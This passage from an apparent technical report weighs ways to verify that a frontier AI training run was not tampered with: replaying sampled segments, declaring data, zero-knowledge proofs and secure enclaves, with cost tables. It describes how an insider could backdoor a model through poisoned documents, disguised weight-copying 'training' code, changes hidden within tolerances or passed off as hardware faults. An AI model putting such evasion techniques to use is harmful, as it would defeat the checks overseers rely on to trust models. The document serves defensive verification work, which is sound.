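An insider who controls a server could make it report the hash of the approved file while running a different one. Banerjee and Aarne would therefore prefer a check that the hardware enforces. The company can also collect a sample of the answers users received and use Karvonen and colleagues' method to test whether the verified weights would have produced them. If the insider gives the altered model only to selected customers, the sample has to include answers those customers received.

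Re-execution provides evidence about how an approved file was made, but it adds little to the hash check, which works for any approved file. Without re-execution, the company might deploy exactly the file that was approved, even though an insider had altered the model before approval.

### What a record is worth if nobody can read the data

Declaring the pretraining data does little to help human readers find a backdoor before the model's release. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year gets through about 40 million tokens, so reading 100 trillion tokens would take 2.5 million people a year. If 250 of the documents were poisoned, one person reading documents at random for a year would have about a one in 10,000 chance of seeing any of them. Declaration is more useful for code and grading instructions, which people can read in full, and for post-training datasets small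 enough to review closely.

The record becomes much more useful once someone suspects a particular behaviour. Banerjee and Aarne think searching for documents that could have caused a known behaviour is easier than filtering for every possible kind of poison, though they still consider it an open problem. In a run like OPEN-1B, investigators could bisect the saved checkpoints, testing one at each stage for the behaviour. If the behaviour appeared suddenly and persisted, ten tests would identify the segment where it began, narrowing the search from 400 billion tokens to about 500 million.

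They could then replay that segment without a suspicious group of documents. If the behaviour no longer appeared, that would be good evidence that those documents had caused it, and the log might show who added them. A behaviour that developed gradually would be harder to trace. Also, nobody would begin such a search for a trigger they had never seen.

Sealed data can also be checked later with detection methods that don't exist yet. The insider can test poisoned documents against today's filters but can't withdraw them when better filters appear. This works only if the company keeps the data and checkpoints for as long as anyone uses the model or trains other models on its output.

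## The cost of checking a frontier run, and the alternatives

Exact re-execution requires the original team to pay to make its run reproducible and a second team to pay to repeat some or all of it. The first cost is easy to overlook and can be much larger than the second.

### What a frontier run costs

Companies publish little about the cost of their largest runs. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, is one of the better documented. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) cites Meta's figure of about 3.8 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations on 16,384 H100 chips. It gives published cost estimates of $60 million to $120 million for a run of that size.

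Training the larger DeepSeek-V4 model took roughly 10²⁵ operations, based on 49 billion active parameters, 33 trillion tokens, and about six operations per token for each active parameter. The newest models from the leading American companies probably took much more, but any figure for them would be a guess, so it is easier to express the computation needed for a check as a share of the original run.

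### The extra cost as a share of the run

Let an ordinary run cost 1. If reproducible arithmetic makes training *s* times slower, the original team pays *s*. A second team that replays a fraction *f* of the steps at the same speed pays *f·s*. Compared with an ordinary run that nobody checks, the extra cost is

(s − 1) + f·s

The table gives this cost in units of one ordinary run:

| Slowdown *s* | Replay 1% | Replay 10% | Replay everything |
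|---|---|---|---|
| 1.016 (measured, short texts) | 0.03 | 0.12 | 1.03 |
| 1.082 (measured, long texts) | 0.09 | 0.19 | 1.16 |
| 1.1 (assumed) | 0.11 | 0.21 | 1.20 |
| 5.2 (OPEN-1B on six machines, before hashing) | 4.25 | 4.72 | 9.40 |

With a slowdown of 5.2, checking 1% of a $100 million run would add $425 million, of which only about $5 million would pay for the replay. Slowing the original run costs more than the check whenever *f* is below 1 − 1/*s*, which is 81% for a slowdown of 5.2 and 7.6% for 1.082. So even when determinism is fairly cheap, a small spot check costs less than making the original run deterministic.

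The slowdown also delays the model. A 90-day run would take 97 days with *s* = 1.082 and 468 days with *s* = 5.2. Few companies would accept the longer delay, regardless of the cost of the chips.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured how much deterministic training slowed a seven-billion-parameter Llama model on one machine with eight H100s. They chose a deterministic version of each operation separately instead of switching on PyTorch's general deterministic mode. Each step took 1.6% longer with texts of 2,048 tokens, 3.9% longer with 4,096 and 8.2% longer with 8,192.

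Their test left out tensor parallelism, which is common in large runs. It splits each layer among several chips, which add up their partial results in every layer. The faster of the two deterministic methods for this addition reduced the connection's speed by 64%. The researchers estimate that this could make each training step 6–10% longer, but they expect the real effect to be small because chips can often calculate while they communicate. They propose special software to avoid the loss.

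The 13% to 50% slowdown that Xia and colleagues measured is less encouraging, because a 1% replay would then add 0.14 to 0.52 of a run. These figures all assume that the second team uses the same type of chip as the original trainer. Most of OPEN-1B's slowdown comes from making results match across different types of chip, so the choice of hardware can affect the cost of checking far more than the choice between a 1% and a 10% sample.

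The two teams may also work at different speeds. If the original team's slowdown is *s*₁ and the second team's is *s*₂, the extra compute becomes (*s*₁ − 1) + *f·s*₂. This matters when the second team emulates the original chips in software, as Hawkeye does. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports one expert's warning that emulating an AI chip takes on the order of 10,000 times as much compute as using it. Replaying 1% of a run that way would take as much compute as 100 runs. Replaying one step in a million would take 0.01 of a run, which is feasible but would catch very little.

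A company can avoid the slowdown from deterministic training by using ordinary software and accepting a tolerance when comparing results. Replaying 1% of the run then adds about 1% to its cost, plus the cost of measuring how much honest runs vary, but an insider can hide changes within the tolerance. For a $100 million run, exact reproducibility would cost an extra $1.6 million to $8.2 million at the slowdowns measured on eight H100s. That seems worth paying to keep insiders from hiding changes this way, particularly since determinism also helps with debugging.

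### What the second team needs

The second team needs machines that the original team doesn't administer, because otherwise an insider could tamper with both the run and the replay. If the original run used 16,384 chips, 164 chips could replay 1% of it in the time the whole run took. They would have enough memory, since the full training state of a 405-billion-parameter model takes about 4.9 TB, which fits on roughly 60 H100s. But the software would have to let a small cluster do a large cluster's computations in the same order, as OPEN-1B's does. Without such software, the second team would have to borrow a cluster of the original size for about a day.

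The team can draw some segments from each day's record once the original team has sealed it, and replay them while training continues. If it left all the replays until training ended, they would take 90 days on 164 chips, and the company will want to release the model sooner than that. Replaying during training leaves only the final segments, the post-training stages and any remaining random draws to check between the end of training and the release. The company should set aside time for these in advance, because a team that asks for a delay at the last moment will be under pressure to skip the check.

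The second team should also build the training software itself from reviewed source code. Baker and colleagues describe an attack that makes the review important. An insider could write "training" code that reads finished weights from a disguised data file and copies them into the model. A replay with the same code would match exactly. Their remedy is to require code that fits a fixed form, which in simplified notation is

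Wᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢ + u(g₁, …, gᵢ)

Wᵢ is the weights, gᵢ is the gradient of the loss on batch *i*, and *u* is a short update rule. The second team connects these parts with its own program, so no part can overwrite the weights directly. The team can also replace the gradient calculation with one it knows to be correct. The substitute may round differently, so it suits testing a few steps within a tolerance better than the exact replay. An insider would have to hide the copying in the part that calculates the loss, where reviewers could focus.

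### Deciding what to do about a mismatch

Even an honest frontier run will probably contain steps that fail to replay. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite rates of about one silent hardware error per 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours. That implies 100 to 1,000 errors in a run like Llama 3.1 405B, which they assume takes roughly ten million GPU-hours. A replay of 1% of the run would therefore include one to ten of them. The second team's own chips would cause about as many errors during the replay, but those should disappear when the team repeats it.

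Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explains why the parties need to agree beforehand on how to respond to a mismatch. The check stops deterring anyone if people can dismiss any mismatch as a malfunction, and false accusations will soon discredit it if they treat every fault as cheating. Cankaya therefore wants the parties to agree on a series of increasingly thorough investigations that ends in a finding of either error or malice, but leaves the details open.

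Inside a company, the second team could start the series by repeating the segment on other machines and checking the software versions. It would then look at which numbers differ. One wrong block of numbers from a chip that later fails its tests suggests a fault, whereas a small change spread over every layer does not. If the cause remained unclear, the team would replay the neighbouring segments and others that the same people or machines had handled. It should also count the unexplained cases, because an insider might disguise several changes as separate faults.

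The company can make the model safe without first proving anyone's guilt, by returning to the last checkpoint it trusts and training again from there. This costs little if the second team finds the mismatch the next day, but nearly as much as a whole run if the team finds an early mismatch only after training has ended. Replaying segments during the run rather than afterward therefore saves both money and time.

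### The added risk of theft

Using a second team increases the risk of theft because it gives more people and machines access to the company's most valuable files. Replaying fewer segments hardly reduces this risk. Even one late segment requires the complete weights, and a model from the last few percent of training is nearly as useful to a thief as the finished one. The training data is less exposed, since the team needs only the batches for the segments it replays.

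The danger of a leak is easier to control than it first appears, because the replay machines need to send out very little. They receive terabytes, but the result can be as short as "match" or "mismatch" for each segment. The company can keep the machines off its network, send data in through a one-way connection, and limit what leaves. The weights of a 405-billion-parameter model take up 810 GB at two bytes each, so leaking them at one kilobit per second would take about 200 years.

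Short secrets remain at risk, however. Cankaya warns that even a few bits could matter when a hostile party controls the machines that process confidential data. People can also carry storage devices out of the room, so it needs guards and searches. A company that already protects its training cluster this well adds a modest risk by building a second, much smaller secure area. If it can't protect the second area, a check meant to guard against sabotage might make theft easier, and the company should improve its security first.

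### Re-execution between parties who distrust each other

Most of the detailed designs for re-execution are for states that want to check each other's compliance with an agreement on AI. This is harder than catching one insider, because each state may suspect the other of cheating and of using inspections to steal its models.

Cankaya's design deals with this by separating the capture of evidence from the replay:

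1. Simple devices on the network cables hash the data that enters and leaves the monitored computers. The inspecting side, called the verifier, receives only the hashes. The owner keeps the data.
2. Later, the verifier picks hashes at random. The owner feeds the matching data into an isolated room in its own data centre.
3. The owner, the verifier and a third party have each supplied computers for that room, with different hardware and software. Each set of computers repeats the calculation.
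4. A result leaves the room only if all the computers agree, and both sides receive the same copy.

Each party needs a small, simple device of its own to compare results, so the system doesn't depend on a chip that both sides trust. Cankaya thinks such a chip is out of reach, noting that nuclear arms-control researchers have tried for three decades and succeeded only with extremely simple ones. Each party's device can hand the heavy calculation to a fast commercial chip without revealing the recorded answer, so a compromised chip has to do the calculation and can't just return the expected result. A company's second team could do the same by keeping the recorded end hashes off its replay machines.

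Cankaya wants the monitoring equipment to cost less than 10% of what the monitored hardware costs, and ideally less than 1%. He also expects accurate replay without a large slowdown, provided the owner avoids calculations whose order depends on timing and records everything that affects rounding. He has demonstrated this for a four-billion-parameter model that generates text, but nobody has yet built the complete system. Training would be harder to monitor than inference because the chips in a training cluster exchange far more data than an inference cluster sends to its users. The monitored area would have to enclose the whole training cluster, or the equipment would have to sample the cluster's much faster internal connections.

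In the 2025 report *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues propose special verification hardware in each data centre and a separate data centre that both sides have inspected. They judge that states can't verify compliance with rules on data-centre computation today but could after about five years of serious effort. Another report from that year reaches broadly similar conclusions.

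Baker and colleagues describe six separate layers of evidence: security features in the chips, network monitoring, physical sensors, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. They pair re-execution with physical sensors such as power meters. Re-execution tests whether the declared work was done as described, and the meters help show whether the chips also did undeclared work. Together they could expose a large secret training run, but they would probably miss an insider who trained a backdoor into a private copy of a model, because that takes so little computation that it would fall within the margin of error.

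### When the checker works for the same company

Most of these measures are unnecessary when both teams work for the same company. The second team can read the data and hold the weights under the company's usual security rules. If it finds something strange, it can question the engineers and inspect their machines without negotiating for access.

In return, the company gives up the independence of the check. An administrator may have access to both clusters, and managers who want to release the model may press the second team to explain away a mismatch. Outsiders also can't rely on the check if the company itself is dishonest.

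An outside party could make the check more independent without seeing the weights. It could hold the sealed hashes, choose the segments, and receive the second team's results at the same time as the company's management. It should also keep the recorded end hashes secret until the second team has submitted its own, though this works only if the original team can't pass them on. Such collusion would be riskier if two internal groups replayed some of the same segments. The second team could also report to the company's board instead of to the managers responsible for training.

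### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof could let an outsider check the training without receiving the data or weights. It uses cryptography to convince a verifier that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. For a training step, the prover might show that it knows a starting state and a batch that match published hashes, and that the agreed training step turns them into a state that matches another published hash. The verifier checks a short file and doesn't have to trust the prover's computers.

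Creating the file takes an enormous amount of computation. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues review the largest demonstrations so far:

| System | What it proved | Largest model | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZKML | One use of a finished model | 81 million parameters | About an hour |
| zkLLM | One use of a finished model | 13 billion | Under 15 minutes |
| VeriLoRA | One fine-tuning step on a small set of added weights | 13 billion | About 250 seconds |

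An earlier system, zkDL, covered full training, but only of image networks with tens of millions of parameters. All these systems also replace the chip's floating-point arithmetic with a form of whole-number arithmetic, so the calculation they prove differs slightly from the one that produced the model. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate that existing methods would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000.

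One proposal would avoid most of that cost by proving only samples of the run. Before training, the company publishes hashes of its training specification, data and starting weights. During the run, it hashes six sets of intermediate values in every layer at every step, while other devices record network traffic. The auditor later picks a step. The company repeats that step on its own chips and supplies the intermediate values, and the proof program checks randomly chosen numbers against the hashes and the rules of floating-point arithmetic. The company still has to re-execute the step, but because of the proof, no outsider needs to watch it or hold the weights.

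The researchers aim for an overhead of about 2–10% on the original run, mostly from making training deterministic. They estimate another 0.33% for a mixture of small and large proofs over a run of 100,000 steps. Only ten of those steps would get a full proof, whereas a 1% replay would cover 1,000. Fully proving one step would take about seven hours on 1,024 chips and cost about $14,000. In a $100 million run of that length, an ordinary step costs $1,000. Proving 1% of the steps in full would cost about $14 million, compared with roughly $1 million to replay them.

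Even a "full" proof checks only a sample of the numbers within a step. The proposed sample is 4,605 numbers from each large matrix product. If at least 1% of the results are wrong, the chance of missing all of them is at most about 10⁻²⁰. If an insider alters one number in 10,000, the sample catches the change only 37% of the time, whereas an exact replay would catch a single altered bit. The auditor can take larger samples, but this takes proportionally more work.

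This proposal could still expose some tampering that replay would miss. The proof program checks the arithmetic against a written specification, so a training framework that secretly changed many of the results would fail the check, even if both teams at the company used it. That would give outsiders some protection against a framework compromised like Thompson's compiler.

None of this is a working system for frontier training yet, and the costs are estimates. Nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of the gradient calculation for a complete language model in floating-point arithmetic. The researchers' first target is a model with only one million parameters, and they say that failure would force them to redesign the method. They expect a deployable proof of concept in about 36 months and list 13 unsolved problems. The first version would not cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement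 learning or training across several data centres, so it would exclude much of current practice. Cankaya treats zero-knowledge proofs as a backup that could replace his isolated room if they become practical.

### Secure enclaves and signed certificates

Trusted execution environments, also called secure enclaves, offer another way to hide the data from an outside checker. AFTune, the system for outsourced fine-tuning, replays blocks of the training inside an enclave. This is still re-execution, but the enclave replaces the independent second team. Users have to trust the enclave's processor but not the chips that did the training.

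The other way is to have secure hardware sign a certificate during the original run. In the design that Baker and colleagues describe for a training cluster, the chips would start only with approved system software. That software would record which code, data and weights the run uses, and sign the record with a key that the operator can't read. AICert, an open-source project that the company Mithril Security released in 2023, offers a limited version that uses a security chip to tie a model's hash to the hashes of its code and data. Nobody has to repeat the training to check the signature. Unlike a matching replay, a certificate is also evidence that the machine used the declared inputs.

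All of this depends on the hardware, and Baker and colleagues doubt that current products would resist a determined attacker. They cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this kind. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke one certified Intel security module. Companies usually can't repair a flaw in the chip itself after manufacture, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

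These weaknesses are more serious if the attacker works in the data centre, because an insider may be able to attack the machines physically over many months. If they stole a signing key, they could certify a fake training run. Two rival states would also have to trust the same chip makers, so Cankaya does not rely on enclaves alone.

### How the three methods compare

| | Replay by an internal second team | Zero-knowledge proof | Secure enclave |
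|---|---|---|---|
| Extra cost | 0.03–0.09 of a run for a 1% replay, at the lowest measured slowdowns | Target of 0.02–0.10 of a run, with few steps fully proved | 11–36% slower training in AFTune, plus its replays |
| Who can see the weights and data | Both teams | Only the original team | The original team and approved code in the enclave |
| Largest demonstration | A whole reproducible run at 1.6 billion parameters; 2,100 exact fine-tuning steps at 7–14 billion | One step of partial fine-tuning at 13 billion | Fine-tuning at 14 billion |
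| Main opening for an insider | Shared software, or influence over the second team | Small changes that the samples miss | Flaws in the chip, or a stolen key |

Internal replay is the most practical choice for a company that wants to catch an insider in its own training team. The checkers can already have lawful access to the weights, so the secrecy of a zero-knowledge proof adds little, and replay covers more of the run for the same money. An enclave is more useful as an addition to replay than as a substitute, because an insider would then have to defeat the chip's security and also avoid the segments that the checkers replay.

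Outsiders who can't see the weights have only less practical options. They can trust a chip maker, wait for better proofs, or negotiate for an isolated room like Cankaya's. A company can keep some of those options open by training deterministically and giving outsiders its sealed hashes now. Outsiders who later gain access to a secure replay room can then test an old run if the company has kept the checkpoints, data, software and some working chips.
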